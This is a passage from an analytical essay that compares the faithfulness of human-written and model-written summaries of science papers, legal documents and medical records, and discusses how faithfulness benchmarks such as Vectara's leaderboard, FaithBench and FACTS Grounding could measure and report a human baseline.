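People's advantage over models seems to grow with the length of the source. On science news, the human lead on faithfulness was 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 for the longest third. Background knowledge wouldn't obviously matter more for a long paper, so the wider gap may reflect a real weakness in how the models handled long texts.

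The comparison may also be out of date. Liu and colleagues collected their summaries between March and May 2026, and all five models have since been replaced. No one seems to have repeated the study with the newer models. It does show that, when paid writers had plenty of time and clear instructions, raters found their summaries somewhat more accurate than single drafts by the leading models of early 2026.

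### Lawyers who didn't know they were being tested

In another study of legal work, Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, compared four legal AI tools with lawyers on seven tasks. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that at least two of the tools, Vincent AI and Oliver, beat the lawyers at summarizing documents. The lawyers did better at editing contracts and researching in a database of company filings.

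Vals AI's *Industry Reports* describes the scores as measures of accuracy or performance against criteria set in advance for each task. A summary could presumably lose marks for omitting a required point as well as for getting one wrong, so the lawyers' lower scores don't show that they were less faithful.

The lawyers also worked under different conditions. According to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), they received the assignments as ordinary client requests and didn't know they were part of a benchmark. They probably put in their usual effort, while the writers in the 2026 study knew their only task was to write a good summary. A law firm deciding whether to use an AI tool needs to compare the tool with its lawyers' normal work. Testing whether models have reached the limit of human ability requires comparing them with the paid writers,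 or preferably better ones.

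## Do people summarize science and medical records more faithfully than models?

A writer can misreport a drug trial even with every number right. For example, if a drug helped teenagers for 26 weeks in one trial, writing that the drug helps teenagers generalizes beyond what the trial showed. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models overgeneralize in this way and compared three of them with experts who write research digests for doctors. In summaries of medical records, omissions are usually the bigger worry.

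### Which changes count

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Half of the abstracts came from general medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half came from journals that cover many fields, such as *Nature*. Two researchers coded a text as generalized if at least one claim about the results took one of three forms. The examples below are shortened.

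| Form | Abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic statement | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced, aspirin resulted in more blood clots than enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations |
| Present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more premature heartbeats | Drinking caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase premature heartbeats |
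| Advice to act | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in patients with heart disease | Doctors should consider the Mediterranean diet for these patients |

A generic statement describes a whole category without a number or a word like "many". The past tense limits a result to the people in the study, while the present tense implies that it holds more widely.

None of these changes makes a claim false. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary only with its source, and they accept that generic statements are sometimes justified and make research easier to follow. But some changes clearly matter. One abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo for 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, which omits the doses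 and the 26-week period and states that the drug is safe.

A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the two main coders (kappa 0.79 to 0.95). The paper mentions blinding only for the third researcher, so the main coders may have known which texts models wrote.

### How the models differed

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts contained one, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

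| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Medical abstracts are an unusually cautious baseline. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 contained a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts did, so 88 of the 100 from other journals must have. A model that described medical trials the way researchers describe results in *Nature* and *Science* would fail this test most of the time.

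Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude, and nearly doubled the odds overall (odds ratio 1.90; 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that idea. Another possible explanation is that the instruction made the summaries longer, which would give them more chances to include a generalized claim. The analysis doesn't adjust for length. The instruction also didn't mention scope, and models and many people may not classify "the treatment is effective" as inaccurate.

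Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because none of the three versions they tested differed significantly from the abstracts. That seems generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broadened the claims of 22 abstracts and narrowed those of only 2. Such a lopsided result would be very unlikely if the model had no tendency either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalized summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, yet they count ChatGPT-4.5 among the six models that overgeneralized. They do so even though ChatGPT-4.5's p-value of 0.047 missed the threshold of 0.025 they had set.

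### How often did the experts generalize?

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee collected the matching digests from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which summarizes new research for clinicians. The odds of containing a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the digests (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The paper's abstract and Utrecht University's news page, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, both report this odds ratio as models being nearly five times as likely to generalize. But odds are the share of texts with a generalization divided by the share without one, and a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of shares. For example, the paper describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries of abstracts as 39 times more likely to generalize, although the share with a generalization rose only from 20% to between 76% and 93%.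 The abstract and the news page, both written by people, therefore exaggerate the paper's finding.

To know how far apart the models and the experts really were, one needs the experts' own rate. The paper shows it only in a chart and never states the number. The same odds ratio of 4.85 fits very different results:

| Experts' digests that generalize | Models' summaries that generalize | Ratio of the shares |
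|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 3.5 |
| 25% | 62% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 76% | 1.9 |

The middle row is a reasonable guess. The digests had 1.35 times the articles' odds of generalizing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the articles generalized as often as the 100 medical abstracts did (20%), the digests' rate would be about 25%, with a plausible range from 16% to 37%. Both rates may be higher, because articles contain more claims than abstracts. The calculation is also rough because the published ratios adjust for differences between articles.

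The odds ratio of 4.85 also averages over models with very different results. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, and one each from ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Compared with the digests, the odds ratio was about 2 for the API version of GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. No Claude model was tested, so the result doesn't show that experts are more careful than models in general.

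### Writing for different readers

The experts knew they were writing for doctors, while the models received only a request for a summary with a title. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers and other writers with a reason to hype research might generalize more than these experts did, and that a model told to write as an expert might generalize less.

The 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues seems to strengthen this objection. In that comparison, journalists' stories for the general public scored below all five models' summaries when checkers looked only at the paper. In the study discussed here, the human summaries were digests for specialists, and people did better than the models. In both studies, the writers who knew they were addressing experts or had stricter instructions stayed closer to the source, so the intended reader may matter as much as whether the writer is a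 person.

House style could also explain some of the gap. Leading medical journals often prefer the past tense for results, and a digest that follows this convention avoids one of the three forms. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers make models report results in the past tense too. That would lower the models' scores, but a summary in the past tense could still misrepresent the paper.

Grawitch goes further in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, arguing that the study treats ordinary interpretation as error. He writes that readers expect a summary to explain what a result means, and that researchers generalize far more freely in their discussion sections than in their abstracts. His point about interpretation is fair, since the coding can't separate a reasonable inference from an exaggeration. But the comparison with discussion sections may not hold in medicine. In *Will AI be overconfident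 about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion.

### Do readers notice the difference?

Changing "the treatment was effective" to "the treatment is effective" is harmless if nobody reads the second version more broadly. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generics in science communication* with 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees (most of them in psychology or biomedicine), and 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The people and models rated 18 one-sentence findings, some written as generic statements, some in the past tense and some with a hedge such as "the study suggests". They rated how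 widely a finding applied on a scale from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (all people).

On average, the past tense lowered that rating by 0.36 points and a hedge by 0.30. These effects are modest, but they show that the wording carries information. Switching from a generic statement to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's.

The groups also read the same generic statements differently:

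| Group | How widely it applies, compared with laypeople | How credible it is, compared with laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A researcher who writes "statins reduce heart attacks" may mean something narrower than the public will understand. An expert's summary can therefore mislead the public even if the expert and the source's authors would agree that it is accurate.

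Peters and colleagues also asked people and models how best to report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic statement, while 64% chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time, often saying that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's. A model's stated reasons may not explain how it writes, but ChatGPT-5's preference fits the habit the earlier study found in older ChatGPT models.

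### Have newer models improved?

All ten models in the 2025 study are now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the study's comparison with experts using newer models. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalizations didn't reliably appear. He presents this as an anecdote, and a test on one paper can't show much more.

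Related work suggests that the problem persists. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences, including 397 scientific findings to be reported in the style of *The New York Times*. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Certainty changed in 44% of the news-style rewrites by GPT-5.4 nano and 75% of those by a Gemini 3.1 model. Across the tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

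Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase, and of 40% after five successive paraphrases. A summary of a summary could therefore drop the "possibly" from a finding in the original report.

These were mostly small, cheap models. Certainty is also hard to judge. The 129 people who rated a sample of the rewrites agreed only weakly with one another, although the judge model matched their average better than a typical individual did. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that media outlets inflate around 30% of scientific findings, but those studies used different scales. The dataset pairs each finding with a sentence from a real news story, so running the same judge on the journalists' sentences would give a better baseline, with people and models on one scale.

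Telling models who the reader is doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarize clinical trials for doctors, patients or insurers, using only the trial record. Unsupported claims were still the most serious fault, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). That score comes from one annotator and 51 outputs, and the study included no summaries written by people.

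### Faithful to the abstract, misleading about the trial

A summarizer can also report an abstract accurately and still pass on its spin. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. For its experiment with cancer doctors, Boutron's team had rewritten each abstract to remove the spin and had replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A".

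In one trial, patients taking treatment A went a median of 5.4 months before their cancer progressed, compared with 3.4 months on the alternative. The difference was not statistically significant. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective", while the rewritten one concluded that it was not more effective. The interval includes a rate of progression 14% higher with treatment A, so the trial didn't establish that it was at least as effective.

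If a model's summary for patients read "Treatment A works at least as well as the other drug", it would be faithful to the original abstract's conclusion but would still overstate the evidence. The abstract also includes the interval, so a careful summarizer could have noticed the problem.

When asked, the models could often detect spin. On average, they correctly classified 67% of the abstracts as having spin or not, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly. But when Yun and colleagues asked how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10, spin raised every model's ratings by more than the 0.71 points it had added to the ratings of Boutron's experts. This doesn't quite prove that models are more susceptible to spin, because a model that uses more of the scale would show a larger gap even if it weighed the evidence in the same way. The rewritten abstracts also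 contained some results that the originals had left out, such as the number of deaths.

Yun and colleagues then had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts in plain language, and three models rated the results. Summaries of the spun abstracts scored higher for benefit than summaries of the unspun ones, by 2.47 points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge, 3.59 with GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. The gap depended more on which model judged the summaries than on which model wrote them. No people wrote or rated these summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human writer would have passed on less of the spin. Journalists evidently pass on much of it, since most of the spin in news stories about trials was already in the abstract.

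Yun and colleagues report that prompting can reduce the effect of spin. Access to the full paper should also help, at least when its discussion section is more cautious than its abstract.

### Doctors and models on medical records

Clinicians have compared doctors' and models' summaries directly, but mostly by scoring them rather than counting errors. Van Veen and colleagues (2024) concluded that the best models' clinical summaries were "preferable to human summaries in terms of completeness and correctness". Peters and Chin-Yee quote this conclusion as being at odds with their own result. The two findings don't really conflict, because a model can summarize one patient's notes well and still change "was" to "is" when it summarizes a trial.

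The largest of the newer comparisons, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), compared 292 physician-written discharge letters from a Dutch hospital with versions written by GPT-4o. Two of eight clinicians rated each pair without knowing which letter was GPT-4o's. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* made a similar comparison for the notes that emergency doctors pass on to the team taking over a patient. Scores in the table are out of 5, with medians for the discharge letters and means for the handoff notes.

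| Document | Measure | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge letters | Correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Discharge letters | Completeness | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Discharge letters | Conciseness | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Discharge letters | Both raters would trust it | 85% | 96% |
| Handoff notes | Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Handoff notes | Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Handoff notes | Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

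Although the gap in correctness for the handoff notes was small, raters found fault with the model's notes about four times as often as with the doctors' notes. The doctors' notes got full marks in 136 of 150 ratings, and the model's in 98.

Mehri and colleagues emphasize that total scores for the discharge letters were equal, at 14 out of 15. But in that total, points for brevity can offset points lost for missing information. The model's letters averaged 124 words and the doctors' 204. Twenty of the model's letters scored 2 or less for completeness, and nine of those lacked the plan for managing the patient. A shorter letter doesn't help a family doctor who needs that plan. Both raters rejected nine of the model's letters and none of the doctors'.

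The equal scores for correctness are weak evidence, because the raters couldn't see the patients' full records. They reported no hallucinations, but they could only have recognized an invented detail if it looked implausible or conflicted with the other letter. A wrong dose within the normal range could easily have gone unnoticed, and so could doctors' mistakes.

According to Mehri and colleagues, *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) found summaries by doctors and GPT-4 comparable in accuracy and quality.

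Raters in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* could check the simulated primary care records being summarized. They gave the AI summary the higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases. They found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and what appears to be 12 in the clinicians' summaries. According to one AI summary, a doctor had raised a diabetes patient's medication because the disease was getting worse, but the patient had tolerated the starting dose well and nobody had repeated the blood test yet. The next doctor might have treated the patient for a worsening that no test had shown.

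### Omissions and harm

Raters usually find more omissions than hallucinations in models' summaries of patient records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. In Kornblith's study of emergency visits, the numbers of omissions and hallucinations were much closer. Neither evaluation gives comparable counts for summaries written by doctors.

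Lin and colleagues trained a program on doctors' summaries to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would have included. The program then lists those that a model's summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten such sentences for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. The clinicians saw each sentence with a model-written explanation of its background, which may have made it seem more important. Doctors leave things out too, so running the program on their summaries of the same 25 hospital stays would show whether 5.6 is unusual.

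Few of these studies measure harm. The handoff study's safety scores favor doctors, but they don't show which kinds of error lowered the model's score. Williams cites a study in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged that 44% of those could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. If such errors were independent, about 6% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one serious hallucination. No matching figure exists for doctors, and counting hallucinated sentences misses omissions, such as an allergy left out of the summary.

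### What the doctor knows and the record doesn't

A doctor who has treated a patient has two sources, the record and the patient. Suppose a woman is going home after treatment for heart failure, and her daughter mentions that she will fill her mother's pill box every week. The doctor puts this in the discharge letter because the family doctor will want to know who manages the pills. Nobody wrote it in the notes because everyone on the ward already knew. The statement is true and useful, but a judge with only the notes would have to call it an extrinsic addition.

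Doctors also write down conclusions that nobody stated. If a patient describes burning and frequent urination and the doctor prescribes an antibiotic, the note may read "urinary tract infection" even if neither of them used the words. This makes it harder to judge software that drafts notes from recorded visits. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 15% to 35% for models that write clinical notes, but adds that such studies typically apply strict rules that don't allow for clinical inference. Some of those "hallucinations" may be diagnoses that any doctor would have made, but others are real inventions, since early systems also added diagnoses that the conversation didn't support.

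The daughter's pill box would count against the doctor in a source-only check. In the Dutch study, where raters saw both letters but not the full record, it would make the doctor's letter look more complete and could make the model's letter look as if it had left something out, although the model was never given that detail. Only the doctor who wrote the letter could confirm it, and a doctor finishing several letters at the end of a shift might have confused two patients.

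## How should a benchmark measure and use a human baseline?

Someone choosing a model to write summaries is more likely to look at a leaderboard than at the studies described so far. A leaderboard could include human summarizers and score them the same way as models, but the best-known faithfulness leaderboards have published results only for models.

### What the leaderboards score

Vectara's detection program gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. If a model declines to summarize an article, that article doesn't count against it.

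FaithBench uses human annotators instead. It contains ten models' summaries of 75 articles from Vectara's original leaderboard, 750 in total. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) explain that contradictions and unsupported information are labeled "unwanted", additions that world knowledge supports "benign", and unclear cases "questionable". They report that 53% of the summaries contained something unwanted and another 20% contained something benign or questionable, so the error rate is 53% or 73%, depending on whether the last two labels count as errors. Both figures are unusually high because the benchmark's creators picked articles on which detection programs often disagreed.

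Tamber and colleagues also run a newer leaderboard. Its judge, FaithJudge, is a model that receives annotators' labels for other responses to the same source before it judges a new one.

Google's FACTS Grounding covers summaries and other responses based on a document of up to 32,000 tokens. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set out its original rules. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the rules and the requests but replaced the judges.

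| Test | What it scores | What counts as a failure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summaries of over 7,700 articles | A detector score below 0.5 | One trained program |
| FaithBench | 750 summaries of 75 articles | Depends on which labels one counts | People |
| FaithJudge leaderboard | Summaries and other responses based on documents | An unsupported claim or an invalid response | One model, shown human labels |
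| FACTS Grounding | Responses to 1,719 requests | One unsupported claim, or not meeting the request | Two models, averaged |

### Reading a score with no human beside it

Without a row for human summarizers, a leaderboard can show readers only which models make fewer errors by the judge's standard, and even that ranking is uncertain. Tamber and colleagues compared rankings of ten models, which form 45 pairs, and found that Vectara's leaderboard ordered 16 pairs differently from FaithBench's annotators, while FaithJudge ordered 6 differently. A random ranking would differ on about 22. The comparison puts Vectara's program at a disadvantage because FaithBench's articles were selected based on disagreements among several programs, including Vectara's.

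Readers also can't tell how good a score is. Cheng and colleagues compared the ratings of their two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with human ratings of 320 responses. The rates below follow from the accuracy and recall they published.

| Judge | Share of supported responses it passed | Share of unsupported responses it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 32% |

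The leaderboard averages the two judges' scores, so a writer who never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%, not 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top grounding score, 74.2%. If the leaderboard included a row showing that careful people scored 78%, readers could see that the model was only about four points behind them. Without that row, readers could take the score to mean that the model fails on a quarter of requests.

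This calculation is rough. By the same arithmetic, a writer whose responses were all unsupported would still score about 42%, yet OpenAI's o4 mini scored 29.3%. Responses that didn't meet the request probably explain part of the gap, but in the first version of the test they lowered scores by only 1% to 5%. The judges are probably harsher on some models than on others, and they may treat human writing differently too.

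### Testing conditions change the human score

Missing and poorly described human baselines are common across AI research. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They argue that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and models. They also offer a checklist for designing and reporting better baselines.

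*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, sets similar requirements. Developers should state how many people took the test, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and give readers another point of reference. Faithfulness leaderboards could adopt this last rule immediately, with almost no effort.

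An experiment with questions about images shows how much testing conditions matter. Kang, Wang and colleagues (*HumanVQA*, 2026) first examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks made of such questions. Of these, 52 gave no human score, only one mentioned a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. They then tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten benchmarks.

Some participants saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and they got 66.9% right. When participants read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people under the first set of conditions, but only six did under the second. A report could therefore claim that most models had overtaken people by using the first set as its baseline.

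People can also do badly for reasons that have little to do with ability. One of the benchmarks, V*, asks about small details in large images. Its creators reported human accuracy of 98.95%, but participants in the experiment never exceeded 60.6%. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen. They recommend letting people zoom in, or else labeling the score as limited by the display.

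For summaries, the closest equivalent to viewing time is reading time. A person given 15 minutes to summarize a 20,000-word report can't read it even once, so their errors would mostly be due to the time limit.

### Choosing the writers and setting the task

A team adding a human baseline to Vectara's leaderboard would first have to choose whether to test professionals doing their usual work or skilled writers with plenty of time.

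A human baseline also depends on how well the writers understand the material. Vectara's articles include a news feature about panic attacks and a passage from a technical manual about the pins that set how a chip starts up. A good freelance journalist could summarize the feature accurately but might misread the manual. The leaderboard would need either engineers to summarize the manuals or separate human rows for general writers and specialists.

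People and models should then get exactly the same source, instructions, description of the reader and target length. Vectara's prompt sets a maximum length but no target, and it doesn't specify a reader, so a journalist might explain terms that an engineer would leave unexplained.

The prompt also gives models a set sentence for declining to summarize a passage that is unreadable or has too little content. People would need the same option, but declining can distort the results. Suppose a writer declines the five hardest of 100 articles and makes errors in five of the other 95 summaries. The measured error rate is 5.3%, but it would be 10% if the writer had also summarized the five hardest articles and got them all wrong. Vectara publishes each model's answer rate and limits its top-25 chart to models that answered at least 95% of the time. A fairer comparison of two writers would also give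 their error rates on the articles both summarized.

The team should record how long each summary took, how much the writers were paid and which tools they used. If the writers may look things up or revise their drafts, the team should also report results for a model that can do the same.

Ruling out AI help is hard because writers working at home can paste the source into a chatbot even if they have agreed not to. The safest option would be to have them work in a supervised room. A cheaper option is a text editor that records typing and blocks pasting, although someone could still retype a model's summary from a phone.

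### Checking what they wrote

Judges shouldn't know who wrote each summary, so the team should remove names, standardize the formatting and shuffle the order. Style may still reveal the writer. Liu and colleagues found that people used a more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences than models, while models followed the order of the source more closely. Rewriting the summaries to hide these differences could change their claims, so it is better to ask human judges afterward to guess who wrote each summary and check whether the result still holds among those who guessed wrong.

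The next step is to split each summary into claims and check every claim twice, first against the source alone and then against outside evidence. The search for outside evidence has to exclude copies of the human summaries, or a published mistake could confirm itself. Each claim then falls into one of four groups:

| Claim | Source-only check | External check |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | Passes | Not needed |
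| Missing from the source but true | Fails | Passes |
| Missing from the source and false or unverifiable | Fails | Fails |
| Contradicts the source | Fails | Fails, whatever the web says |

The team can apply the strict rule itself by failing any summary with at least one bad claim. Leaving this to the judges is risky, since Zhang and colleagues found that people judging whole summaries are often more lenient than the rule.

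A benchmark should count true additions separately because judges handle them inconsistently. On FaithBench, FaithJudge flagged 81% of the summaries with unwanted content, 40% of those that annotators had labeled benign, and 13% of those with no problem. With a judge like this, the score of a writer who adds background won't match a rule that allows true additions or one that counts them as errors.

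Inflation and misleading omissions should have separate scores as well. *CHI* (2026) points out that a single faithfulness score treats three wrong names and three wrong numbers as equally bad, although they are different failures that need different remedies. Likewise, a summary that turns "may" into "does" needs a different remedy from one that leaves out a side effect.

Omissions are the hardest to score, because someone has to decide what a good summary would include. Another part of Google's test suite, which asks models about images, addresses this by having annotators list the essential facts for each question. A judge then checks separately whether a response covers most of them and whether it contradicts anything. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro covered the essentials more often than GPT-5 (68.4% against 59.9%) but avoided contradictions less often (57.3% against 64.7%).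 Which model is better depends on whether an omission or an error would harm the reader more.

Before seeing any summaries, specialists could read each source and list the results and caveats that readers need. For the magnesium trial, the list would include the finding that people woke just as often. At least two specialists should make the list, since they will disagree about some items, and only the items they agree on should count as essential.

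The team then needs to weight the errors by harm, and the choice of weights can decide which writer scores better. Suppose one writer gets 30 dates wrong and another gets 10 drug doses wrong. If a wrong dose counts twice as much as a wrong date, the second writer has fewer error points, 20 to 30, but if it counts ten times as much, the second writer has more, 100 to 30. There is no correct ratio, but the team can choose one before seeing the results and publish the unweighted counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

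Finally, careful people have to check the judge on separate samples of human and model summaries, so that the team can correct for the judge's mistakes on each kind. FaithBench's labels wouldn't be enough for this, because they cover only summaries by models.

### How many summaries does it take?

Suppose that 5% of people's summaries and 10% of a model's are unfaithful. A study should have a good chance of detecting a difference that large, and the usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The number of summaries needed from each group is about

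n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 summaries per group.

Fewer documents are enough if people and the model summarize the same documents and tend to fail on the same ones. Documents on which both fail or both succeed don't help to show which does better. The random variation comes from documents on which only one fails. If d is the share of such documents, the total number needed is about 7.84 × (d − 0.0025) / 0.0025.

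| Documents on which both fail | Documents on which only one fails (d) | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (errors unrelated) | 14% | 430 |
| 2.5% (half of people's errors shared) | 10% | 310 |
| 5% (all of people's errors shared) | 5% | 150 |

These figures assume that the documents are independent and that each writer contributes only one summary. If 22 people wrote about 20 summaries each, one careless writer could noticeably raise the human error rate. If the errors of each writer had a correlation of even 0.05, the study would need nearly twice as many summaries. It is better to hire many writers and ask each for only a few summaries.

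A benchmark needs many more summaries if its judge is imperfect. The judge in the earlier worked example would measure these rates as 13.5% and 17%, and detecting that smaller gap would take about 1,650 summaries per group.

Many published comparisons don't report uncertainty. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined 227 papers that compared AI systems using judges' scores. Among the papers eligible for each check, about 46% reported any uncertainty and about 20% reported repeating the comparison. The study also found that none of 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, an 80-item chatbot test, was larger than the smallest difference the test could reliably detect.

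Leaderboards may leave people out because human summaries take so long to write. Writing 430 of them takes about 108 hours at 15 minutes each, or 860 hours at two hours each. But a leaderboard needs to collect them only once, because it can compare every later model with the same human summaries. A random sample of Vectara's 7,700 articles would also be enough. The summaries would have to stay private so that developers couldn't train on them. Google already keeps half of the requests in FACTS Grounding private.

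### Is matching people good enough?

Once a team has measured a human baseline, the obvious standard is parity, meaning that a model is good enough if it makes no more errors than people do.

One argument for parity is that zero error may be impossible. Jacovi and colleagues cite research suggesting that the way developers train language models inevitably allows some false text, whatever the model or data. They expect factual accuracy to remain a research problem for the foreseeable future. This argument is less convincing for summaries than for answers from memory, because a summarizer has the source text. Tamber and colleagues note that a program that simply copied parts of the article would technically avoid hallucinations. Zero unsupported claims is therefore clearly achievable, though the summaries could be clumsy and leave out something vital. Eliminating misleading omissions probably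 isn't possible, since people can't agree on what a summary must include.

The better argument for a human baseline is that people are the realistic alternative to the model. If a hospital rejects a model because 3% of its letters contain a serious error, a doctor will write the letters instead. If 5% of the doctor's letters contain one, rejecting the model makes patients less safe. The same reasoning favors people when they make fewer serious errors. The argument applies only if someone is available to write the summary. For the millions of documents that nobody would pay a person to summarize, the alternative is to skim or ignore them.

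A model and human summarizers can have the same average error rate but spread their errors differently. If 1,000 journalists each summarize the same new study for a different website, and each has an independent 5% chance of misreading it, about 50 of the summaries will be wrong, and a reader who compares a few will probably notice. If every website instead uses the same model with the same prompt, there could be a 5% chance that nearly all 1,000 summaries are wrong in the same way. The expected number of wrong summaries is about the same, but if the model misreads the study, a reader who compares a few summaries will probably find the same mistake in all of them.

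Real journalists aren't independent either, since many copy the same press release. And a developer who finds a recurring error in a model can fix it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with 1,000 journalists. Still, an average error rate alone doesn't show how often the same errors repeat, so benchmarks should measure this by having several people and several runs of each model summarize the same documents.

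A second objection is that a model's summary may reach readers unchecked. A press officer normally sends a draft to the scientist, and an editor may question a journalist's figures, but a summary at the top of a search page goes straight to the reader. If people's errors are usually caught before publication and the model's aren't, the model can make fewer errors and still do as much harm. The fair comparison is then between the summaries readers finally see, after any checking.

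Average human work is also a low standard in some fields. A model that matched British university press offices in 2011 would exaggerate the causal claim in a third of its press releases about correlational research. If a model matched the abstracts in leading medical journals of the 1990s, two in five of its abstracts would include a figure or detail that the paper contradicts or omits. Developers shouldn't build a new system to that standard when careful checking could do better. If a model matches the usual writer, switching to it won't make the summaries worse, but they may still be unacceptable.

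When the stakes are high, a careful expert is a better comparison, and an absolute limit may be better still. Vectara calls factual accuracy "non-negotiable" in healthcare and law. No doctor or lawyer could meet that standard if it were taken literally, but a limit on dangerous errors could be workable. A hospital might require that fewer than one letter in 1,000 contain an error that could seriously harm a patient. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need to check about 3,000 letters carefully against the full records and find no such error.

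Even showing that a model is as faithful as people takes more evidence than most benchmarks collect. A small study that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the two are equal. Suppose both have a true error rate of 5%, and a team wants to show that the model's rate is at most two percentage points higher. With 80% power, the team would need about 1,900 independent summaries from each group.

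An absolute limit, such as one dangerous error in 1,000 letters, also stays the same even if people's error rate changes. If doctors start relying on models for their first drafts, a new human baseline will partly measure the models. The hospital can hold its doctors to the same limit.
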